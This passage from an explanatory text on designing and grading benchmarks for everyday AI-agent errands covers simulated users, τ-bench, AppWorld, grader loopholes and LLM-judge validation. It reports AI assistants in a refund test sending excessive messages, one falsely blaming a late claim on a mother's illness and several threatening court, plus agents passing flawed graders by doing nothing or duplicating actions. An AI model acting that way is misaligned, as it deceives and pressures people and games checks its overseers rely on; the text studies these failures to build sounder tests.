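3. On Wednesday at 5 p.m., when the woman asks about a restaurant, the agent also rereads the pharmacy's page. It finds the new closing time and asks the brother to come before four.
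4. On Thursday, the brother fetches the papers and reaches the pharmacy in time.
5. The agent confirms with him that he has the medicine.

The list shows several facts the world must contain. The father must be able to answer a message and sign a note by Thursday. The brother must be free early enough to visit him and still reach the pharmacy before four. If the brother worked until half past four, the silent change would make the hard errand impossible, unless somebody else could go. A written solution shows only that one route works, though, and a good agent may find another that the author never considered.

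Some testers make a task impossible on purpose. In Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can't Get?* (2026), six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim period had ended. The assistants could read the live web, but the testers intercepted every outgoing message, and simulated recipients replied. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of a member of parliament. Fable 5.1 told five organizations about the illness of the user's mother and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim. Three of the assistants threatened to go to court.

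For an impossible errand like this one, the task writer has to show that no legitimate route exists and define success differently. The agent succeeds if it tries the reasonable options, stops, and tells the user that the money is gone. A benchmark with only solvable tasks would never reveal behavior like the 50 emails, and might even reward the persistence behind it.

### Whole projects

The 32 projects in *HandsOffBench*, from December 2026, link many more steps than a single errand does. They run in a changing simulated world with 70 web applications, 194 services that keep their own records, and a place for the agent to run code. Each project has several subtasks and can take thousands of steps to complete. Programs that inspect the end state and graders that follow a rubric score each project on an average of 195 criteria.

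The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a more developed one. No combination of model and harness completed a whole project.

The second result sounds much worse than the first, but it largely follows from it. Suppose a project has five subtasks and the agent completes each with probability 0.385, independently of the others. It then completes the whole project with probability

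$$0.385^5 \approx 0.008,$$

which comes to about 0.3 projects out of 32. To finish half of such projects, it would need to complete about 87% of the subtasks. Linked subtasks aren't independent, of course. One early mistake can spoil several later steps, so failures should pile up in some projects and leave others intact, and a few complete projects would have been less surprising than this calculation implies. Still, the zero mostly shows how far a rate of 38.5% is from what a user would need.

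Chua also gave agents some of the subtasks on their own, with the same scoring criteria. The agents did substantially worse on these subtasks within complete projects than in isolation. The difference must be due to what comes before the subtask in the project, since neither stricter grading nor a harder selection of subtasks can explain it.

As with the late checks in *VibeLifeBench*, the cause may be earlier mistakes or forgetting over a long history. Let $p$ be the success rate on a subtask with correct inputs, $q$ the rate with wrong inputs, and $c$ the share of runs in which the inputs are correct. If length did no harm of its own, the success rate within projects would be

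$$cp + (1-c)\,q.$$

With $p = 0.6$, $q = 0.1$ and $c = 0.7$, that gives 0.45. Inherited mistakes alone could then cause a drop from 60% to 45%, with no loss of memory or attention.

Inherited mistakes call for checking each stage before the next one starts, while a long history calls for better notes or a better harness. To tell the two causes apart in the pharmacy example, the tester could give the brother a properly signed note on Wednesday, whatever the agent had arranged, without restarting the run, and see whether the agent still rereads the closing time.

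### What makes a task hard

Builders often sort tasks by how well a model does on them. Long and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro three times on each of their 134 cases and labeled 69 easy, 46 medium and 19 hard by its average score. The labels carry over to other models, though they don't explain why a model fails. GPT-5.5 averaged 93.4 out of 100 on the easy cases and 22.0 on the hard ones, and it passed only one of the 19 hard cases in all three attempts.

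Long and colleagues therefore also recorded which of six sources of difficulty each case contains. They call the resulting list the case's complexity profile. The pharmacy errand, as it now stands, has all six:

| Source of difficulty | In the pharmacy example |
|---|---|
| Several services depend on one another | The rules are on a web page, the brother is in the messaging app, and the conference is in the calendar |
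| The starting records contain faults | An old note gives the closing time as 8 p.m. |
| The request leaves part of the goal unstated | The brother needs written permission |
| Stored knowledge needs upkeep | Someone should correct the old note before the next prescription |
| Something changes during the run | The pharmacy moves its closing time to 4 p.m. |
| The agent must recheck its result after a change | The agreed visit at 5 p.m. no longer works |

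The researchers then compared how well the profile and the subject area accounted for differences in scores between cases. If $y_i$ is the score on case $i$, $\bar y$ the average over all cases, and $\hat y_i$ the score one would predict from the label alone, the explained share of the variation is usually

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

A value of 1 would mean that the label predicts every score exactly, and 0 that it is no better than the overall average.

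| Group of models | Subject area | Complexity profile |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| Middle | 12.9% | 21.1% |
| Weak | 17.7% | 16.1% |

Among strong models, a task's profile explains about twice as much of the variation in performance as its subject area. 机器之心 gives the plausible reason that "daily life" covers both adding one event to a calendar and coordinating email, reminders, contacts and documents. Among weak models, the subject matters more than the structure of the task, perhaps because these models still lack basic skills in some areas.

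The shares are small, however, and even random labels would account for some of the variation. Ten subject areas assigned at random to 134 cases would account for about 7% on average, so 9.6% is only slightly above chance. Six random yes-or-no factors would account for about 5%. By that comparison, the profile's 18.6% is a real effect, although the chance level would be higher if the researchers treated each combination of factors as a separate category. Even so, the profile leaves more than four-fifths of the variation among strong models unexplained. A builder can use the six factors to check that a task set is varied, but not to determine how difficult a task is.

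The factors are also associated with different kinds of failure, according to 机器之心. Dependent services, faulty records and unstated goals made agents take more steps, often without more success. When a task required agents to maintain stored knowledge, they tended to follow the request literally and stop too early. When something changed during the run, they often finished without checking whether their result still held.

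These comparisons use different tasks, and a task with an unstated goal may also be longer or involve more apps. Paired versions of the same task give cleaner evidence. The tester can run the pharmacy errand once with the permission rule in the woman's request and once with the rule only on the pharmacy's page, keeping everything else the same. The difference in success then shows how much having to find the rule hurts performance, as in Zhou and colleagues' comparison of stated and unstated dangers.

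## Simulating the user and other people

In the pharmacy errand, the father has to sign the permission note, the brother has to collect the medicine, and the woman has to approve any payment. A test of daily life needs people like these because an assistant can't get everything it needs from records. Someone may never have written down a preference, and somebody has to be willing to make the trip.

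Builders can provide the user and other people in three ways. A fixed script sends prepared messages at set times or after set delays, as in *VibeLifeBench* and Gaia2. Every agent deals with the same person, but the script can't answer questions its author didn't foresee. A language model with a persona and a goal can answer almost anything, though it may answer wrongly. Real participants are the most faithful but the slowest. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) allowed participants 35 to 40 minutes for four shopping tasks. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), having GPT-4.1 play the customer cost about six cents per task. Most benchmarks with conversations therefore use a language model.

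### One conversation, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) introduced a design that later benchmarks followed. It gives the simulated customer private instructions and the agent a written company policy, then checks the database at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks.

The follow-up, *τ²-bench*, divides the simulated customer's instructions into what the customer knows, doesn't know and wants. In one retail task, the model simulating the customer plays Ivan Hernandez, who has ordered several things, including an air purifier. He knows his name, user ID and ZIP code, but he doesn't know whether the order has shipped and has forgotten his email address. Under general guidelines, the model must reveal information only as the agent asks for it and never invent details.

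Hernandez asks when the order will arrive. The agent first has to identify him by email or by name and ZIP code, so a made-up email address would cause a problem immediately. When the agent reports that the order hasn't shipped, he asks to cancel only the air purifier. The policy doesn't allow that, so he asks to cancel the whole order if the refund can go to a gift card. The shop refunds the original payment method, so if he paid by credit card, he has to refuse, and the order should remain unchanged. The model then writes a marker that ends the conversation. Other markers indicate a transfer to another agent or a situation that the instructions don't address.

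Small lapses by the simulated customer can make the agent more or less likely to pass. If Hernandez listed all his conditions in the first message, the agent would have little left to find out. If he politely accepted a refund to his card, the agent would cancel the order as he asked and fail the task.

Simulated users often make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had two annotators check each conversation in a sample where GPT-4.1 played the customer. The simulated customer made errors in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the retail ones. Errors serious enough to prevent the agent from completing the task occurred in 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the retail ones.

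### When the user can act too

In *τ-bench*, only the agent can change the records. *τ²-bench* added a telephone-support domain in which the customer has a simulated phone with 30 tools, such as switching airplane mode on or off. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records and can't operate the phone. Formally, the state now has two databases and a shared history, and each side observes only part of it:

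$$s = (s_{\text{agent's database}},\; s_{\text{user's database}},\; s_{\text{history}}).$$

In one task, the customer's phone has no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent asks him to check the phone's status. The model playing the customer calls a tool run by ordinary code and describes the result in its own words. The customer turns off airplane mode, which doesn't restore service, and then reinserts the card. The grader checks whether the phone is connected.

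The simulated customer made errors in only 16% of the 50 telephone-support conversations that annotators read, and serious errors in 6%. Barres and colleagues attribute this to the customer's tools, since a model that can look up the phone's status has less to invent. But the telephone tasks were also new and built by a program, so clearer tasks may account for part of the improvement.

This design can also separate solving a problem from guiding somebody through it. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to direct the customer than when it controlled all the tools itself, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. The customer's persona also mattered. Agents did better with a patient office administrator than with a retired librarian who worries that restarting her phone will erase her photos. When the customer had no persona, agents did about as badly as with the librarian,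 or worse, so leaving the persona out doesn't produce an average user.

Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, released *τ³-Bench* (2026) in March. It adds spoken calls and a bank whose rules are spread across 698 documents. It also fixes tasks in the older domains. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. The later scores below come from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* for telephone support, Artificial Analysis for banking and Sierra's *τ-voice* for calls.

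| Domain | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone support, in text | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025) | 99.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Banking, in text | about 25% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) |
| Older domains, by voice | 30% (OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.0, August 2025) | 67% (xAI's grok-voice-think-fast-1.0, April 2026) |

Telephone support tasks no longer distinguish the best agents. A score of 99.3% also means the simulated customer can't still be making serious errors in 6% of conversations, unless agents can recover from them. Banking tasks remain hard, mostly for reasons unrelated to the simulated customer. GPT-5.2 completed only about 40% of them even when given exactly the documents it needed.

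The spoken calls use the same tasks and database check as the text version, so they show how much a user's circumstances can matter. GPT-4.1 writes the caller's words, and other software adds an accent, street noise and the distortion of a phone line. A separate model decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt. The three voice systems in the first comparison scored 31% to 51% with clear audio and orderly turns, but 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. Many calls went wrong at the start, when the agent misheard a name or an email address and couldn't identify the caller.

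### Users with moods, habits and unstated wishes

*VitaBench*, which covers delivery, restaurant and travel errands, lists each tool's preconditions in its description rather than in a policy document. The simulated users have profiles based on anonymized platform data and may be impatient, anxious, indifferent or detail-oriented. They reveal their requirements gradually, and mention some only if the agent asks. For example, the agent can't look up a user's dietary restrictions, but it can ask about them or infer them from past orders.

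When *VitaBench* appeared in 2025, the best agents completed 48.3% of the 300 tasks within one area and 30.0% of the 100 that combined several. Most failures came from reasoning (61.8%) or tool use (21.1%), and only 7.9% came from handling the conversation. That last figure may be low partly because the simulated user is cooperative. *τ-Emotion-Bench*, from October 2026, makes the user's emotional behavior central to the test and includes 173 tools in ten domains.

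*VitaBench* gives each user a finished list of wishes, whereas *LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) simulates how a wish arises, using a theory of human reasoning based on beliefs, desires and intentions. Suppose a woman with a sore knee passes a gym on a rainy evening. Her beliefs include lasting facts about herself and her view of the present situation, such as that the gym will be crowded. Her desires are things she might want, such as a ride home, a recipe or some exercise. Her intention is the desire she decides to pursue.

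The simulator follows a person along a realistic route through a city, with a time, place and weather for each stop. At some stops, it retrieves nine possible desires that suit the person's beliefs. A language model removes those that don't fit and ranks the rest. The simulator then chooses the desire with rank $r_i$ with probability

$$P(I_i) = \frac{e^{-r_i}}{\sum_k e^{-r_k}}.$$

If all nine remain, the first has about a 63% chance, the second 23% and the third 9%, so people usually do the expected thing, but not always. During the conversation, the simulated user remembers what the assistant has said and reacts badly if the assistant repeats itself.

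The benchmark follows 120 simulated users through ten events each, which gives 1,200 scenarios in eight areas of life. In the gym example, the woman might ask for a short workout, which is her stated intention, and expect it to spare her knee, which is unstated. The researchers score both with LLM judges:

| Model | Stated intentions completed | Unstated intentions recognized | Unstated intentions completed |
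|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.9 | 52.2 | 48.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.0 | 49.2 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 75.8 | 59.3 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.4 | 40.3 | 33.8 |

For the three stronger models, the scores for recognizing and completing unstated intentions are close, which suggests that agents fail mostly because they don't notice the need. When the need had come up in an earlier conversation, completion fell as the history grew longer, while completion of stated requests stayed stable. *LifeSim* grades only the conversation, so it is a better test of whether an assistant understands a person than of whether it can run an errand. The open model Qwen3-32B played every user in these tests, so even an assistant that asks a good question depends on that model to answer properly.

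### Real people in the customer's place

Two studies kept the tasks of *τ-bench* and replaced the simulated customer with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 participants play the customer in all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

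The simulated customers were easier to serve. They gave more information at once and complained less. The table compares the share of messages with each feature when people or GPT-4o played the customer:

| Feature of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

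Zhou and colleagues turn each comparison into a similarity score. If $M$ is the simulator's rate and $H$ the human rate, the score is

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100.$$

For politeness, that gives $2 \times 15.3 / 64.3 \times 100 \approx 48$. The overall index averages four groups of such scores with two other measures: how closely the agent's success rates match and how closely the customers' ratings match. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index, 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. More capable models were not reliably better simulators.

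Simulators reproduced the agent's success rates better than they reproduced customers' behavior. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent's success rates differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points across levels of difficulty, compared with 8.1 points between one group of people and another. A simulator can therefore sound unlike a customer and still give roughly the right success rate, but it is less useful for judging how the service felt. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale. The participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful.

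Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated customers can either understate or overstate an agent's success rate with human customers. They grouped the retail tasks by how many times GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from zero to five, and chose three tasks from each group. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but in only 39.0% of attempts at those where its simulated success rate was 60%.

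Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that succeeds in 20% of simulated attempts at a task will fail five in a row with probability $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. The task then counts as impossible in simulation, and if the agent ever succeeds with a person, the simulation appears to have underestimated it. The gap at 60% is harder to explain this way, but it is based on only three tasks.

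The differences between groups of people are stronger evidence. The simulated success rate averages 50% because its six levels run evenly from 0% to 100%. White American participants who speak Standard American English averaged 50.6%. Black participants who speak African American Vernacular English averaged 39.4%, and those aged 55 or over averaged 33.4%. The gap between the two dialect groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A single simulated customer hides such differences, even when its average happens to match one group's.

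An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. On all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o as the agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Anyone comparing two agents' published scores therefore needs to know whether the same model played the customer for both.

Human participants are an imperfect standard too. Seshadri and colleagues reviewed 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Some of these mistakes are realistic, since people misunderstand and leave things out. But the participants were following written instructions about somebody else's order, and a real customer is less likely to forget, for example, that she wants to keep her air purifier.

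Because each study's main comparison used one agent, the studies show that simulators can distort an agent's measured success rate, but not whether they change how agents rank. If a cooperative customer raised every agent's score by about ten points, the ranking would stay the same. It could change if some agents gained more than others, for example because they rarely ask questions and depend on customers who volunteer all the details.

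### Simulated and recorded behavior

Using recorded behavior avoids the problem of role-playing. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected three months of activity by 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, including searches, purchases and conversations with customer service. They gave language models a user's profile and history and asked them to predict what that user did next. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 overall. History beyond about 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text) didn't reliably help.

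Predicting what one person will do is harder than playing a believable customer, so the low score alone doesn't discredit simulated users. It is more worrying that the models predicted too much activity, made different people too similar, and made dissatisfied customers too polite. The last two errors match what the *τ-bench* studies found, and all three would affect a daily-life test. Simulated relatives would answer every message and agree to every request, so an agent would never learn to deal with relatives who don't reply.

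### Attempts to make simulators more reliable

Prompting simulators to act more like people has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new persona prompt for GPT-5 mini based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the error in success rates rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with prompts that limited politeness, which narrowed the gap for some of the groups the simulator matched worst.

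Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation did no better. The highest index among them was 67.2, and one, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. Agents succeeded less often with these four than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, so a low success rate does not prove that a simulated user is realistically demanding.

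The more promising remedy is to have the language model control less of the simulation. In the telephone tasks of *τ²-bench*, code determines what the customer sees and what happens when he presses a button. Where that isn't enough, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds.

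### A user who answers two hours late

The pharmacy example can divide the work in the same way. Suppose the brother writes at 11 a.m. on Thursday that he can reach the pharmacy at 3:30 p.m., half an hour before it closes, but has no time to fetch the signed note and the identity card from his father. A courier could take them to the brother's office in an hour. The agent needs the woman's approval to pay the courier, and she is at her conference.

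Code determines everything that affects the result. The woman replies two hours after each message and approves any courier that costs up to $25. A language model writes only the wording of her replies. Its instructions include what she knows, such as her father's address and her own schedule, but not the pharmacy's new closing time or its rule about written permission. If the agent asks her what the brother should bring, she tells it to check with the pharmacy. The brother has separate instructions, so he doesn't know what she has told the agent.

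The papers must reach the brother by 3:30 p.m. The courier needs one hour and she takes two to answer, so the agent has to ask by 12:30. An agent that reads the brother's message at 11 and asks immediately gets approval at 1 p.m., with time to spare. One that first spends two hours looking for a cheaper courier gets an answer at 3 p.m., too late for the papers to arrive on time. The delay is fair if the agent can expect it, so her replies earlier in the week should also take about two hours.

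The wait also tests restraint, since an agent might pay at noon without approval or send her a reminder every ten minutes. The simulated woman must not answer sooner to help the agent. The run must not end when she thanks it, because she may write "Great, all sorted!" as soon as the agent says that a courier is on the way, while the medicine is still at the pharmacy.

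## Checking what the agent did

The result can depend on which evidence the grader reads. A grader that reads only the conversation would pass a run that ends with the woman's premature thanks, but one that reads the pharmacy's records would fail it. A check can accept bad work (a false pass) or reject good work (a false failure).

### Six kinds of evidence

The table runs roughly from the most objective evidence to the least.

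| Evidence | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| End state | Whether the requested result exists, such as a collected prescription | How the agent got there, and changes in records the check doesn't read |
| Difference between start and end state | Extra, altered or deleted records, such as a second courier order | Anything the agent undid before the end, and private records it only read |
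| Milestones | How far a failed run got | Good routes that skip a milestone, and later steps that undo one |
| Record of tool calls | Attempts, order and timing, such as a payment before approval | Whether a call had the effect it reported |
| Files produced | Content that exists nowhere else, such as a permission note | Wrong content, if the check only looks for certain words |
| Wording of replies | What the agent told the user | Whether it was true, and correct answers in unexpected words |

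End-state checks vary in how much of the final state they cover. *τ-bench* compares the whole database, so it also catches extra changes, but it fails an agent that reaches a different acceptable result. *Agent-Diff* (2026) grades the differences between the starting and final states of office software, and treats any unexpected change as an error.

Milestones give partial credit, but they can reward work that is later undone. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark on a simulated iPhone, an LLM judge checks the screen at every step, and a criterion counts as met if any step satisfies it. An agent could put the right item in a shopping basket, remove it and still get the credit.

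Only the record of tool calls shows when an agent did something, or that it tried something forbidden and failed. But a tool can report a change it never made. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found this fault in MedAgentBench, a test with medical records. The grader relied on the tool's report and did not check the medical records for the change in any of the 150 tasks that required an action. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) uses the record of tool calls alongside the agent's report. Its agents take over half-finished customer orders, and an agent may correctly report that somebody has already updated an address but then update it again.

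Checks on files often look for signs of the work instead of the work itself. *Veritas* (2026) describes a grader for a statistics task that searched the agent's script for five text patterns. A single line that never ran satisfied all five. In 36 of the 106 audited tasks in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the correct solution still got full marks when one block of its changes was missing.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) audits *τ-bench* runs twice, once for what the agent did and once for what it said about the shop's or airline's policy. It checks the two separately because the agent's replies, though the weakest evidence of what it did, are the only evidence of what the user learned.

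### AppWorld's unit tests

AppWorld is the standard example of state checks on everyday tasks. Its nine apps are simplified versions of Amazon, Spotify, Venmo, Gmail, Todoist, SimpleNote, the bill-splitting app Splitwise, a phone and a file system. According to *ProST* (2025), the apps hold 370,000 database rows on roughly 100 invented people. These people have families and roommates, as *Position* (2026) notes, so a task can refer to someone by relationship instead of name.

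The agent's code can call 457 functions in these apps. The 750 tasks are variations on 250 scenarios, and the average task involves 1.8 apps and 9.5 functions. The builders set aside 168 tasks for a normal test and 417 for a harder one with apps that don't appear in the training tasks. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) notes that the current release has 90 training tasks and 57 development tasks, slightly fewer than the original paper describes.

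Unit tests, which are small programs that each check one condition, inspect the databases after a run. They don't prescribe a sequence of calls, since an AppWorld task often has several valid solutions, as *ToolSearcher* (2026) points out. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, explains the tests for one task. Some coworkers haven't paid their share of a work dinner, and the agent must send each of them a payment request on Venmo. The tests check:

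1. the agent's answer;
2. which database tables changed;
3. that the agent neither edited nor deleted any existing payment request;
4. that the new requests match the expected shares, person by person.

An agent can look up the debts in any order, or send the requests one by one or in a loop, and still pass. If it also deletes an old request, it fails. But because the tests match requests by recipient, they count two identical requests to the same coworker as one, so an agent that bills somebody twice wrongly passes.

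Abrich found the gap by making small edits that introduced errors into the reference solutions to 48 tasks from 16 templates. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 edited runs with missing or wrong work. He also repeated the last change in each solution. In 11 templates, the repetition added nothing to the database. In the other five, it added extra records, which the tests caught in three templates and missed in two, the dinner and a task about a music queue. Adding a test that counts the new records fixed both templates without rejecting any correct run.

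The gap probably hasn't inflated published scores much. Among AppWorld's 2024 baseline runs, Abrich found 29 in which an agent made the same payment request twice, and all 29 had failed anyway. The gap matters more for training, because three published methods reward agents according to these tests, and an otherwise correct run with a duplicate request would earn the full reward. Abrich's edits covered only one kind of unrequested change in AppWorld, so other gaps may remain. In one ordinary run, an agent that was supposed to queue songs also started playing music, and it passed both the original and repaired tests.

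In 2024, the baseline agents passed 1,277 of 8,190 runs (16%) on the two test sets. The best score in Wizwand's list of published results, *Agentic Tool-use on AppWorld Normal*, is 89.3% for April 2026, which corresponds to 150 of the 168 normal tasks. Wizwand's other list, *Task and Scenario Goal Completion on AppWorld normal (test)*, includes a March result of 91.2% of tasks and 89.5% of scenarios. Those percentages fit 52 of 57 tasks and 17 of 19 scenarios, so that result may come from the development set. Either way, the normal tasks leave little room to distinguish the best agents.

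### What an agent scores by doing nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues set two conditions for trusting a result. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent has solved the task. They turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

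In 38% of *τ-bench*'s airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that sends only empty replies passes. This empty-reply agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. In a further 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the grader searched the reply for a piece of text from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

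Several later models also scored below 38% on the airline tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists 30% for GPT-5 at medium reasoning, 20% for o3 and 16% for GPT-4.1. These scores don't make the models less useful than an agent that does nothing, because that agent can never book a flight. But readers can learn little from the total score unless the tester also reports separate rates for the possible and the impossible tasks.

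Other researchers have since corrected many of the tasks. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every airline and retail task by hand and estimated that errors had limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. Some answer keys broke the airline's policy. One required a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows it only if the customer changes or cancels the booking. Another accepted a booking with no free bags but rejected the same booking with three, which was equally valid. Some instructions were ambiguous, such as "pay with the credit card" for a customer with two cards.

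The answer keys for at least three airline tasks listed no action, although the agent should have canceled, changed or booked a flight. An agent that did nothing could pass these tasks too, so part of its 38% score may have come from faulty keys rather than impossible requests.

Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on the old and corrected tasks:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
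|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

Correcting the errors moved GPT-5 from last to first on the airline tasks, so the errors had distorted the ranking as well as the scores. Part of the gain comes from clearer instructions in the corrected tasks rather than from fairer grading.

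The maintainers' documentation, *tau2 bench*, now lists more than 75 fixes based on this review. For testers who want to avoid the doubtful tasks altogether, Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the 26 airline tasks without known faults. The scoring rule still has the same weakness, however. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses 50 airline tasks, gives the rule as a product of two conditions:

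$$r = \mathbf{1}[s_T = s^*] \times \mathbf{1}[\text{the agent told the customer every required fact}].$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. $s_T$ is the final database, and $s^*$ is the database after running the correct actions on a fresh copy. If the agent should change nothing and the task requires no facts in the reply, $s^*$ equals the starting database and an empty reply earns $r = 1$. A tester can prevent this by requiring the reply to state a fact such as "this ticket can't be changed." Running an agent that does nothing takes a few minutes and shows which tasks still give $r = 1$ for an empty reply.

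### Validating LLM judges

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate checking program for each of its 108 tasks instead of an LLM judge, because fixed rules applied to the final state give more reliable and repeatable verdicts. Such rules can check a grade in a course system or a row in a spreadsheet, but not whether a message explains a delay tactfully. Many benchmarks therefore leave such criteria to a judge, and the tester has to find out how often the judge is wrong.

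The basic way to check an LLM judge is to have people grade the same runs without seeing its verdicts, which might influence them. For *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, a labeler graded 120 of 3,759 runs from screenshots and logs. The sample deliberately included many runs on which the LLM judge and a set of programmed checks disagreed. Sampling this way finds errors efficiently but overstates the error rate, so a tester has to reweight the results to estimate the rate for all runs.

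Simple agreement between judge and human can mislead when most work is good. Suppose a person grades 100 pieces of work and accepts 80. Three judges grade the same pieces:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work accepted, out of 80 | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| Bad work rejected, out of 20 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Agreement with the person | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

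Judge A accepts everything and still agrees with the person 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if both graders kept their acceptance rates but gave verdicts independently of each other. Judge B accepts 90 pieces in all, 75 good and 15 bad. By chance, it and the person would both accept $0.9 \times 0.8 = 72\%$ of the pieces and both reject $0.1 \times 0.2 = 2\%$, so $p_e = 0.74$ and

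$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.23.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors, because swapping the judge's and the person's verdicts leaves it unchanged. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) similarly recommends reporting both kinds of error, because graders with nearly the same $F_1$ score can err in opposite directions. In one comparison, a grading system accepted about 181 more unmet criteria per round of grading than another. Judge C in the table would be a poor choice for ranking agents that mostly do good work, because it rejects a quarter of good work, but it would be a good choice for finding runs that a person should read.

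One way to test a judge is to plant errors, so that the correct verdict is already known. *Back to Basics* makes three cases from each recording of a person completing a task: the full recording, that recording cut off just before the last required step, and an empty run. The judge should pass only the full recording. The cut-off version is the most informative test because almost everything in it is correct.

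Side effects are harder for judges to recognize. According to Abrich, the AgentHorizon benchmark includes 232 runs with a harmful side effect, and the best judge on those runs, GPT-5.5, named the type of mistake in only 24.1% of them. A judge's accuracy also depends on whether it gets screenshots. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two judges reviewed runs that benchmarks had failed, and found 14 and 10 false failures with screenshots but 8 and 6 without them. Validating a judge with screenshots therefore doesn't show that it will be as accurate in a benchmark that gives it only text.

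### False passes and false failures need separate audits

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* examined only failed runs. In WebArena, whose tasks take place on imitation websites, the grader had rejected acceptable answers in 5 of the 23 failed runs. The audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 failed runs in WorkArena, which tests office work in a browser, so WorkArena's record checks seem to be the safer design.

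Abrich looked for false passes in the same benchmark. He filled in one extra field on otherwise correct WorkArena forms, and the grader passed all 36 of these runs when it checked them once after submission. WorkArena has a script that watches for such changes, but it stores its warning in the web page, and the warning is usually lost when submitting the form loads a new page. The two audits don't contradict each other, because a check that overlooks extra changes produces no false failures, and so reading failed runs won't reveal the fault.

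When a grader wrongly fails good work, it is easy to blame the agent. During the work on *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a programming study, researchers found 28 defects in their own graders, of which 24 failed good work and 2 passed bad work. They had first blamed the model for all but one of the 28. They now suspect the answer key when several independently produced solutions agree with one another but not with the key.

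A false failure makes a good agent look worse and can slow training. A false pass can reinforce bad behavior during training, as well as making a bad agent look better.

### Four checks for the prescription

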